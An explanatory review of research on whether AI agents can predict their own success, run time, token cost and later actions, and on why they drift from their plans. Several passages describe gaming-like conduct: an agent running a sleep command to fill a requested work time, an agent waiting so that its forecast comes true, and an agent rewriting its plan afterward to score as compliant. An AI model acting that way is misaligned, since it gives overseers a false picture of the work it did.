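Here logit(*q*) is the logarithm of the odds, *q*/(1 − *q*). A negative *b* lowers every estimate, and an *a* below 1 pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. On tasks not used for fitting, the correction reduced the calibration error of forecasts made before the work from 14–55%, depending on the model, to 7–13%. The correction may not fit if the tasks or the model change.

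Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small Qwen model for stating probabilities of success close to the final outcome in text-based household tasks. The model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare, since the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The model also became better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

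Other methods estimate the chance of success without asking the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one that bases its estimate on 48 numbers summarising a run, including how confidence changes from step to step. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained a classifier on the model's internal activity when it chose its actions. On database tasks with a Qwen model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the 48-number method and 0.62 for the probabilities of the words the model wrote.

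Methods based on a model's internal activity ranked successful runs above failed ones most accurately in all nine combinations of model and task tested. This suggests that the activity contains information about success that is missing from the model's output. But the models were small, the runs lasted at most ten turns, and the researchers did not compare the classifier with the agents' own stated estimates. The classifier also used the actions from the whole run, so it detected past failures rather than forecasting them.

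## Can agents predict how long a task will take them and what it will cost?

Agents usually overestimate how long a task will take and underestimate how many tokens it will use. These forecasts help somewhat in identifying which tasks are large, much as agents' estimates of success help somewhat in identifying which tasks are feasible. For a single run, the forecasts are often too inaccurate to use for planning.

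### Forecasts of time

In October 2026, *AgentTime* compared agents' time forecasts with their actual run times on 222 tasks from 18 existing test collections. The tasks ranged from answering multiple-choice science questions to reproducing AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, and Fable 5.1 worked in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code. The agents had no time limit.

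| Agent | Median forecast | Median run time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times | 0.89 |

The typical error includes both overestimates and underestimates. With an error of 2.6 times, a forecast for a ten-minute task might be 26 minutes or 4 minutes. The slope is the β defined earlier, and its ideal value is 1. With a slope of 0.89, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast about eight times as long.

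Sol and Fable have the same slope, so Sol's larger error comes mainly from consistent overestimation. Its forecasts were about three times too long on average, compared with 1.3 times for Fable and 1.4 times for Astra.

Forecasts were much worse in an earlier experiment, the program-rebuilding runs described above. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a forecast as the first line of their work, and most forecasts were around an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. The slope of forecast against actual time, with both on log scales, was 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. This means that when a program took ten times as long, Opus's forecast was only about 1.7 times as long and GPT-5.5's about 1.5 times.

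Opus looked accurate in that experiment because its average run time happened to be close to its usual guess. About 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time, compared with 1% of GPT-5.5's. On the programs Opus finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were too long by about as much as GPT-5.5's.

The later agents may be better forecasters, but the wider mix of tasks could also explain much of the improvement. A model could get a good slope over 18 collections by predicting a minute for every science question and an hour for every program rebuild, without being able to predict which rebuilds would be quick and which slow. Chance variation in run times also pulls the slope towards zero, more strongly when the tasks are alike.

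In another experiment on rebuilding programs, the researchers gave Opus 5 and Sol the documentation, and then a sandbox in which to try the program, before asking for a forecast. The extra information did not make either model consistently more accurate, and Sol predicted longer times. Sol tended to stop after about half an hour whatever the program, so information about its own stopping habits would have been more useful for forecasting than information about the program.

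On much shorter tasks, older models made larger overestimates. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) used 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds, from printing "hello world" to implementing a search-pattern engine. The median forecast was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure of four to seven times describes only these two models. The median forecasts of two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were too short, and neither model's forecasts correlated significantly with the actual times.

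Garikaparthi also tested forecasts on six longer tasks with tools, such as building a landing page and debugging a project with several files. These forecasts were off by a factor of five to ten. The sample is small, but it suggests that the errors also occur on tasks that take longer than a few seconds.

Models can tell short tasks from long ones when the difference is large. On randomly chosen pairs, they picked the longer task almost every time. Garikaparthi then chose 26 harder pairs, on which four models were right between 46% and 58% of the time. In 11 of these pairs, the task with the higher difficulty label finished sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two, which suggests that it judged time by apparent difficulty. The pairs were chosen to make that approach fail, and the times could be close (9.4 and 10.1 seconds in one case), so the low score is weak evidence about ordinary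 tasks.

### Forecasts of tokens before the work starts

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (April 2026) tested how well eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could predict their own token use on 500 software repairs. Before each repair, the agent could read the code and run the existing tests but was told not to fix anything. It then estimated how many input and output tokens it would use at each stage. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens.

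All eight models underestimated how many input tokens they would read and how many output tokens they would write on most repairs. The errors were worst for input tokens. Forecasts of these stayed within a narrow range even when the actual number was in the millions.

The prompt included a worked example that estimated 1.27 million tokens for one bug, which could have influenced the forecasts. But the example did not cause the underestimates. When the researchers removed it for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the underestimates became more severe and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

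Token use is hard to predict partly because it varies by chance. When an agent repeated the same repair four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. But some of the variation between repairs could be predicted without asking the agent. For another purpose, experts had roughly rated how long each repair would take a human developer, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.32 with token use. The agents' forecasts were measured with a different kind of correlation, so the figures are not directly comparable.

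Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a repair as to do it. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many and still achieved a moderate correlation, so longer investigation did not guarantee a better forecast.

### Ranges of remaining cost

An agent that makes a forecast during a run can use what has already happened. Lin and colleagues (June 2026) used their replay method to collect forecast ranges from five models, including GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.7, in four environments: a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse business. In the warehouse, the budget covered weeks, storage space and money instead of tokens.

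In all twenty pairs of model and environment, predicted ranges that missed the true figure were more often too low than too high. On successful runs, even the best pair's ranges contained the true figure only 50% of the time. For software repairs, the ranges contained it between 6.5% and 44% of the time, depending on the model.

The models that completed the most tasks did not always make the best forecasts. On the search questions, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 76%, but only 23% of its predicted ranges contained the true cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often, but 37% of its ranges did.

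Models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that failed, they still treated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run. Some of this delay may be unavoidable, because runs that exceeded their budget counted as failures, and it may not be clear halfway through that a run will exceed its budget.

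These warnings could still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model declared success impossible would have cut the tokens used on failed runs by 28% to 64%, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Early stopping would have saved the most with GPT-5.2 Instant, ending 124 of its 215 failed runs, and the least with Opus 4.7, ending 62 of 169. Savings were largest on the warehouse and software repair tasks. They were close to zero on the search questions, where most runs were too short for an early stop to matter. The calculation leaves out the cost of asking for a forecast at every turn, so the real savings would be smaller.

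### A forecast from past runs

An operator with records of earlier runs can forecast the cost without asking the agent. *TokenCast* (September 2026) trains a small statistical model on such records and updates its forecast after each call. It describes a stretch of a run by three numbers: the number of calls *n*, the growth of the context *g*, and the extra tokens *b* beyond what those calls would have used if the context had stayed at its starting length. When stretch B follows stretch A, the extra tokens for the two together are

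*b*(A then B) = *b*(A) + *b*(B) + *n*(B) × *g*(A)

The last term counts the tokens from A that remain in the context once for every call in B, since each call reads them again. For example, if an agent opens a 5,000-token file and then makes 40 more calls with that file in its context, the file adds 200,000 tokens to the rest of the run.

The researchers compared this method with the agents' own forecasts and with a simple baseline, the median token use in past runs. The table gives the average error on software repairs, in thousands of tokens. For scale, GPT-5.4's median run used about 245,000 tokens in one harness and 315,000 in the other.

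| Model doing the work | Before the work: agent | Before: statistical model | Before: past median | During the work: agent | During: statistical model | During: past median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 152 | 144 | 179 | 126 | 80 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | 151 | 171 | 122 | 89 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 164 | 158 | 193 | 132 | 70 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 195 | 213 | 232 | 158 | 106 | 177 |
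| Qwen3.8-27B | 221 | 192 | 284 | 173 | 124 | 198 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 265 | 272 | 302 | 214 | 152 | 218 |

Before the run began, the agents and the statistical model were about equally accurate, and each did better for three of the six language models. During the run, the statistical model's errors were 27% to 47% smaller than the agents'.

A comparison with the past median shows that the agents gained little from watching the run. Before the work, their errors were 12% to 22% smaller than the median's. During the work, they were only 2% to 13% smaller, even though the agents could read the record of the run and the median was not based on it.

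The agents' ranges were also too narrow. On tasks that the researchers ran many times, agents gave ranges meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time. Ranges given before the work contained it 53% of the time, and those given during the work contained it 77% of the time. The figures for *TokenCast* were 82% and 91%.

Asking the agent works better when the kind of task is new. The statistical model's error in predicting remaining cost was 47% larger than the agents' on kinds of task missing from its training records. After it trained on 20 tasks of the new kind, its error was 15% smaller than theirs. An engineer could therefore start with the agent's forecast and switch to a statistical one after a few dozen runs.

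### Why too much time and too few tokens?

It seems odd that an agent would overestimate how long it will take but underestimate how many tokens it will use, since longer runs generally use more tokens. The studies of time and tokens used different models and tasks, which may partly explain this. None of them compared both forecasts on the same runs.

The time forecasts may be long because models learn durations from descriptions of human work. Garikaparthi points out that training data contain plenty about how long tasks take people, but a model has no direct access to its own speed. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a home computer. Providers also sell the same model at different speeds, so a forecast could become wrong without any change in the model.

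Agents do, however, give different estimates for themselves and for humans. In a preliminary experiment for *AgentTime*, researchers asked how long a task would take "you", a frontier AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast engine for the Lua programming language, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a human.

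The explanation fits short tasks better. Neither model predicted that it would finish short tasks faster than a person, but both predicted that they would finish long tasks about ten times faster. Their forecasts were also closer to the actual times on longer tasks. The models may account for agents being much faster than people when forecasting large projects, but not when forecasting small ones.

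Some evidence also suggests that models lack a sense of their own speed. Sol, Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same median forecast of 15 minutes, although Sol's median run was less than half as long as Fable's. When the researchers asked Sol how long a finished run had taken, its answers were typically within 7% of the actual time if the record contained times. When they removed timestamps and other clues, which are also unavailable before a task starts, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4.

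An obvious source of error in token estimates is that agents reread their earlier text at every call. In runs by Sonnet 4.5, rereading stored text was the largest expense in every phase of the work, even at the provider's discounted price. An agent that bases its estimate mainly on the code it will write would miss most of this expense.

But rereading cannot fully explain the underestimates. The models in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* also underestimated their output, which is not counted again when the model rereads it. Lin and colleagues counted only new tokens at each turn and still found underestimates everywhere. Agents probably also underestimate how much work a task will need.

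An agent can underestimate how much work a task needs and still overestimate how long it will take. Suppose an agent expects a repair to take 100 steps of 30 seconds each, but it takes 200 steps of 6 seconds. The agent forecasts 50 minutes and finishes in 20, so its forecast is 2.5 times the actual time. But twice as many steps can mean reading four times as many tokens, as in the earlier example, so its token forecast could be only a quarter of the actual number. These figures are invented, but researchers could test the explanation by also asking agents to forecast their number of steps.

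People tend to make the opposite error and underestimate how long their own tasks will take. The psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross studied this bias, called the planning fallacy, in 1994. A common explanation is that people imagine the work going smoothly and pay too little attention to how long similar tasks took before.

Agents' token forecasts look more like the planning fallacy than their time forecasts do. An agent that imagined a smooth repair would leave out the tokens it uses on failed attempts, which can be substantial. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on repairs that every model failed than on repairs that every model solved. The same mistake would make an agent too confident of success. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies tested what agents imagine or leave out when they forecast.

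### Working for a requested time

An engineer could avoid the need for a forecast by telling the agent how long to work. This requires a different skill, because the agent can check a clock as it goes and does not have to know in advance how long the task will take.

In its main experiment on this skill, *AgentTime* gave each agent every task three times, requesting a different duration each time. The requested durations ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and the longest for a task was typically 16 times the shortest.

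| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in run time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

Of the three agents, Fable made the most accurate forecasts but was the worst at working for a requested time. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, yet it usually worked for close to the time it was given. An agent's skill at forecasting is therefore poor evidence of its skill at working for a requested time, and vice versa.

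Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed rather than for the time requested. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time had more effect when there was always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, Fable worked for 4, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

Fable had trouble with short requests partly because it started thinking before it checked the clock. In one run, it had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question, but it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes. That run was in Codex, during a test in which Fable and Astra swapped harnesses. Most of the gap between the two remained after the swap, so it came mainly from the models rather than the harnesses.

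An agent can meet the request without using all the time for work. The researchers read the records of 49 runs in which Astra finished a multi-step task on time. In 11, Astra was still changing the result or running a necessary job in the last fifth of the run. In 24, it was checking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command that lasted until the time was nearly up.

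More time also usually did not improve the result. For all three agents, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher on about a quarter. On one computer-use task, however, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

An agent could make its forecast come true in the same way, by waiting until the predicted time had passed. GPT-5.5 showed no sign of this in the earlier experiment on rebuilding programs. It usually stopped long before the time it had predicted, even though the forecast was the first line of its output and it could read it throughout the run. As agents get better at keeping to a requested time, an accurate forecast will be weaker evidence that the agent knew how long the work would take.

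## Do agents carry out the plans they write?

Agents that are free to act often depart from the plans they write, especially long ones. In tests of three models from September 2026, agents carried out every planned step in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. Agents can often predict which tool they will use next, but are much worse at predicting exactly how they will use it.

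Plans are only indirect evidence of how well agents predict their own actions, because a plan may not be a prediction of what the agent will do. A few experiments have directly tested agents' predictions of their later steps, but mostly just one step ahead.

### Predicting the next tool call

Two of these experiments were meant to make agents faster. Correctly guessing the next tool call lets the harness issue it while the model is still reasoning, which reduces the time spent waiting for the tool. In both experiments, the agent's own model made the guess on a separate branch of the conversation, so the agent never read the guess.

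In *Speculate While You Reason*, from July 2026, two small Qwen models answered research questions and served airline and retail customers. Before each tool call, the model read the record of the run and predicted the call without reasoning first. A prediction counted as correct only if the tool and all its arguments, such as the wording of a search query, matched the call the agent then made. With no special training, Qwen3-4B averaged 29% correct and Qwen3.5-4B 33%. Both did better on customer service (36% to 47%) than on research questions (21% to 28%), perhaps because there are many ways to word a search. Training roughly doubled both averages.

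Each model predicted its own calls better than smaller models from the same family did. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 29% on its own calls, while the best smaller model scored 19% on them. This is weak evidence of privileged access, because a larger model may be better at predicting any agent's calls, and there was no comparison with a different model of similar ability.

In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Just after the model began to reason, a second branch had to write a tool call immediately. Across five sets of tasks, this branch named the right tool between 75% and nearly 100% of the time. The highest figures may reflect how easy the tool was to predict, since always guessing "search" would do well on tasks that are mostly searches.

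The exact arguments were harder to predict than the tool. On GAIA, a collection of questions for general assistants, the early guess had the right tool 98% of the time but the right arguments only 8% of the time. Guesses made after 80% of the reasoning had the right arguments 61% of the time, and guesses made at the end 97.5%. The model seems to have settled most of the details while reasoning, so an earlier guess could not include them. Many of the wrong guesses were still close, typically matching the first 18 tokens of the actual call, often a third to a half of its length.

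On GAIA, the model's confidence helped distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. It gave the tool name an average probability of 0.90 when the guess was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. On customer service tasks without reasoning, the two averages were almost identical.

Forcing the model to name a call also produces a wrong forecast whenever the agent makes no call. This happened on 11 customer service turns. Bai and colleagues judged that the agent should have made the guessed call on nine of them, so those guesses may have been better decisions than the agent's own, even though they were wrong as forecasts.

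Asking the question on a separate branch also matters for tool calls. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), asking models to judge whether they needed a calculator or a search tool changed whether they used one for up to almost half of the test questions.

### Predicting several steps ahead

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested forecasts up to six steps ahead. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models played invented people in the Trust Game, an economics experiment. In each round, the player decides how much of $10 to send to a partner. The amount triples on the way, and the partner returns some of it. The researchers had each model forecast how much it would send in later rounds, then compared the forecasts with what it sent.

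The model knew in advance how its partner would behave, for example that it would return $3 every time. Even so, the average error grew almost steadily as the forecasts looked further ahead, except for the smallest model with the two more generous partners. This suggests that models can get worse at predicting their own behaviour further ahead even when they know what the environment will do. But these were old models predicting the behaviour of fictional characters, and six rounds is short compared with several hundred tool calls.

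None of these experiments tested whether an agent can predict, at the start of a long task, which tools it will be using an hour later. The closest substitute is the plan that many agents write before they begin. An agent can usually read its plan as it works, so the plan is more likely to match its later actions than a separate forecast would be.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task. Each model could choose a fixed list of steps, a list to revise along the way, a goal divided into smaller goals, or several alternative plans. An ordinary agent loop then included the plan as text but did not enforce it. Each run was limited to 24 actions.

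A rule-based checker removed lines of the plan that described no action, matched the remaining steps to the agent's recorded actions, and counted the plan as followed only if every step appeared in the stated order. Extra actions in between were allowed. For example, one agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It looked on one countertop, found the mug on another, and then did the rest as planned.

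| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Tasks on many different websites (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Tasks on simulated websites (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three rows, which excludes Gemma's 12% on software repairs. The main text gives 66% to 69% for WebArena, but the paper's table gives lower figures.

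All these percentages are rough, because it is often unclear whether a run followed its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on only 71, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about 55. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The checker's kappa with each of them was similar (0.31 and 0.34). The checker also counts an attempted step as done even if the attempt fails.

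### How the length of a plan matters

Longer plans offer more opportunities to depart from them. If an agent keeps each step with probability *q*, independently of the others, it keeps a whole plan of *n* steps with probability

P(plan kept) = *q*ⁿ

Oota and colleagues group plans by length, so we can estimate *q* by using the middle length of each group as *n*. On Mind2Web, Qwen kept 31.5% of its plans with four or five steps, so *n* is 4.5 and *q* is 0.315^(1/4.5), or about 0.77. The table repeats this calculation for longer plans and for WebArena.

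| Steps in Qwen's plan | Mind2Web: plans kept | Mind2Web: implied *q* | WebArena: plans kept | WebArena: implied *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 31.5% | 0.77 | 59.1% | 0.89 |
| 6–7 | 17.9% | 0.77 | 39.7% | 0.87 |
| 8–10 | 8.6% | 0.76 | 18.4% | 0.83 |

The formula fits Mind2Web well. It also shows that an agent can follow most of the steps in a long plan and still usually deviate at least once. With *q* at 0.77, an agent would follow about seven steps of a nine-step plan on average, but would follow all nine only about a tenth of the time.

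On WebArena, the formula does not fit Qwen's results. With a constant *q* of 0.89, Qwen would have kept 35% of its nine-step plans, about twice the actual share. The other two models had a fairly steady *q* there, between 0.91 and 0.93. On the household tasks, Qwen's *q* fell further, from 0.80 for plans of four or five steps to 0.61 for plans of eight to ten.

The implied *q* probably falls with plan length because agents write longer plans for harder tasks, or run out of actions before they finish. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would not by itself explain the fall. If the mixture were the same at every length, the long plans that agents completed would mostly be for easy tasks, and the implied *q* would rise.

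The steps also depend on one another. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates how many steps an agent has to reconsider on average when a random step fails, including the failed one. For a ten-step plan, the average is 5.5 if each step relies on the one before, 3 if the plan consists of two separate chains of five steps, and 1 if no step relies on any other.

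The checker's errors compound in the same way. If it failed to recognise one step in ten, it would mark about 65% of ten-step plans as broken even if the agent had carried out every step. Some of the apparent decline with plan length may therefore come from the checker's errors.

### Plans that someone else supplies

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, April 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The researchers supplied the plans, so the results are more about how agents follow instructions than how they predict their own steps. The standard plan had four phases: exploring the code, writing a test that reproduces the bug, patching the code, and validating the patch with tests. The other seven settings removed, added or reordered phases, repeated the plan during the run, or gave no plan.

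Their compliance score combines three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does other kinds of work.

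The score is the cube root of their product. In one run, the agent wrote a test to reproduce the bug before exploring the code, then patched and validated. All four phases appeared, so coverage was 1. Three of them (reproduce, patch, validate) were in the right order, so order was 3/4. If the agent did no other kind of work, fidelity was 1 and the score was

(1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

The run still failed to fix the bug. In another failed run, the agent explored the code and patched it but skipped the rest of the plan. Coverage and order were both 0.5, and the score was 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers the score more than doing a phase out of order, because it reduces two of the three fractions.

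Devstral followed the standard plan most consistently, though it often did extra work. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs and write one for harder bugs. Devstral and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. GPT-5 mini followed it slightly less closely in successful runs, though this could be chance. This difference does not show that the plan was unhelpful, because a model that follows the plan mainly on hard bugs will have many failures among its most compliant runs.

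Agents also followed much of the standard plan when nobody gave it to them. Devstral usually went through the same four phases without being told to, and GPT-5 mini went through most of them. Some apparent compliance is therefore a habit from training, so a high compliance score does not show that the agent was using the plan.

Still, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and the two DeepSeek models had the largest drops. Repeating the plan every five steps, to keep it recent as the context window filled, helped all four fix more bugs. But only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, and compliance stayed about the same for the others.

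An incomplete plan could be worse than no plan. When the plan omitted the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral reproduced and fixed fewer bugs than they did with no plan. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because altered plans often led it to write tool calls in the wrong format. This happened on 349 bugs when the plan had no reproduction phase, and on 413 when the only change was an added summary at the end.

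Compliance averaged 13% lower on harder software tasks, where agents often kept exploring and patching without reaching validation. This comparison used only 31 tasks, because the models could solve so few of the others.

### When is a departure a mistake?

Some agents in Liu's study benefited from ignoring the plan. When the researchers gave Devstral a plan that put the patch before the reproduction test, it often kept to the usual order, which let it confirm the bug before trying to fix it. In other cases, agents failed because they followed the plan. Some wrote a reproduction test as instructed, but the test was faulty, and they kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one, although only 4 to 16 of these differences persisted when the researchers repeated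 the runs.

Tewari's theory explains why the same departure can be sensible in one setting and a mistake in another. When a step fails, the agent can repair the plan, write a new one or give up. In simplified form, the first two are worth

repair = *V* − lost quality − cost of repair − σ × steps changed

new plan = *V* − cost of planning − σ × steps changed

where *V* is the value of completing the best plan still available, and σ is the cost of each changed step to people who were relying on the old plan. The agent should choose the better option, or give up if both are worth less than an alternative such as handing the task to a person.

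Suppose fixing the login is worth 100 points. Repairing the old plan would take effort worth 5 points, give a result worth 10 points less, and change two steps. Writing a new plan would take effort worth 8 points and change eight steps. If nobody has read the old plan, σ is zero, and the new plan scores higher, 92 to 85. If the engineer has approved the old plan and each change makes her 2 points worse off, the repaired plan scores higher, 81 to 76. These figures are invented, and Tewari checked the theory with numerical simulations rather than by running agents. The theory implies that as planning takes less effort, other people's reliance on a plan will become the only reason to keep a worse one.

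The compliance scores above penalize good and bad departures from a plan equally. If the login agent abandons its plan because the bug turns out to be in a third-party library, it loses as many points as if it had forgotten the plan, and an alarm based on the score would go off in both cases.

Some researchers have begun to score plan revisions separately. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one model judge to assess whether the agent's actions follow its latest plan and another judge to assess the plan's quality, including whether a revised plan deals with the problem that prompted it. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) also uses a model to judge separately whether the agent completed its plan and whether it replanned well. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) assesses revisions by whether they bring the plan closer to one written by a person and whether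 the agent then succeeds more often.

If an agent is scored only against its latest plan, it can depart from a plan and still score well by rewriting the plan afterward. It would be better to keep the original plan and record what the agent learned before it changed course. Researchers could also compare the two plans by rerunning the agent several times with each one from the point of departure. If the old plan usually failed from that point, the departure was probably sensible. They would still have to judge separately whether the agent should have told anyone who was relying on the old plan.

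### Making software enforce the plan

Enforcing a plan is one way to test whether departing from it does more harm than good. For each type of plan, Oota and colleagues built a separate program that gave the model the plan's steps in the required order. The table compares success rates when the agent could depart from its plan, when software enforced a fixed list of steps, and when software enforced whichever type of plan worked best for that model and collection.

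| Tasks | Model | Free to depart | Fixed plan enforced | Best type enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | DeepSeek | 48% | 56% | 92% |
| Household tasks | Qwen | 54% | 55% | 80% |
| Household tasks | Gemma | 15% | 52% | 60% |
| Software repairs | DeepSeek | 36% | 37% | 44% |
| Software repairs | Qwen | 22% | 30% | 33% |
| Software repairs | Gemma | 13% | 25% | 29% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 47% | 37% | 58% |
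| WebArena | Qwen | 34% | 36% | 58% |
| WebArena | Gemma | 30% | 29% | 38% |

The fixed plan is the closest test of whether departures were harmful, because the agent gets one attempt and cannot revise its steps. Enforcing the plan helped Gemma greatly on household tasks, but Gemma succeeded on only 11% of those tasks without a plan, so the plan may have helped mainly by organising its work. On WebArena, enforcing the plan lowered DeepSeek's success rate by ten points, which suggests that its departures there were often useful.

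The best type of plan always beat leaving the agent free, but enforcement was not the only reason. The researchers chose the best type using the same results, which makes it look somewhat better than it would on new tasks. In four of the nine rows, the best type was the one with several alternative plans. The program carried out each alternative, usually three or four in all, from a fresh start, and a judge chose the most promising result. These extra attempts explain only part of the gain, because enforced plans still did better by 12 to 38 points on household tasks and 15 to 23 on WebArena when free agents working without a plan also had three attempts and the same judge.

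The models were poor at choosing which type of plan to use. DeepSeek succeeded on 72% of household tasks when it chose the type itself, compared with 92% when it always used several alternatives. Across all the models and collections, their choices suited individual tasks no better than the same choices shuffled randomly among the tasks.

On household tasks, agents completed every step of a fixed plan in 54% to 73% of runs, depending on the model, even though software kept the steps in order. When the software let them revise the remaining steps as they went, they completed every step in every run but succeeded at only 55% to 66% of the tasks.

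## Why do agents late in a task depart from what they set out to do?

Late in a task, an agent is reading a long record of its own work, and models tend to repeat mistakes and continue patterns they find there, even when these no longer fit the goal. The agent has also learned things it did not know at the start, so some departures are sensible. Recent agents keep to their goals much better than agents did in 2024, at least when nothing pushes them to do otherwise.

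### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The earlier formula for keeping a whole plan assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested a similar assumption with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model had a dictionary that gave each word a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

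The models became less accurate as the task went on. All but the smallest got the first addition right almost every time, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have given it an 86% chance.

Either the length of the context or the errors in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, the researchers kept the number of turns fixed and rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old errors did not automatically produce new ones.

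When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. But even the very large models became less accurate as the number of errors in the record of earlier answers increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to write the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

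Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue patterns in their context. That context also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have worked out each turn from scratch.

Models without reasoning did better when they could see only the most recent turns. This works for keeping a running total, but an agent repairing a login service may need something it read two hours ago. Asking models to check their earlier answers was less effective because the checks filled the context window and sometimes introduced new errors.

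Reasoning gives less protection when the context contains a failed attempt at the same problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check those solutions first. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, one wrong solution reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 was much less affected, with accuracy changes between +1 and −6 percentage points over four contests.

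Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new answers were closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written from scratch were. An agent that first blames the session store for the login bug might likewise keep proposing similar fixes after a test rules out that explanation.

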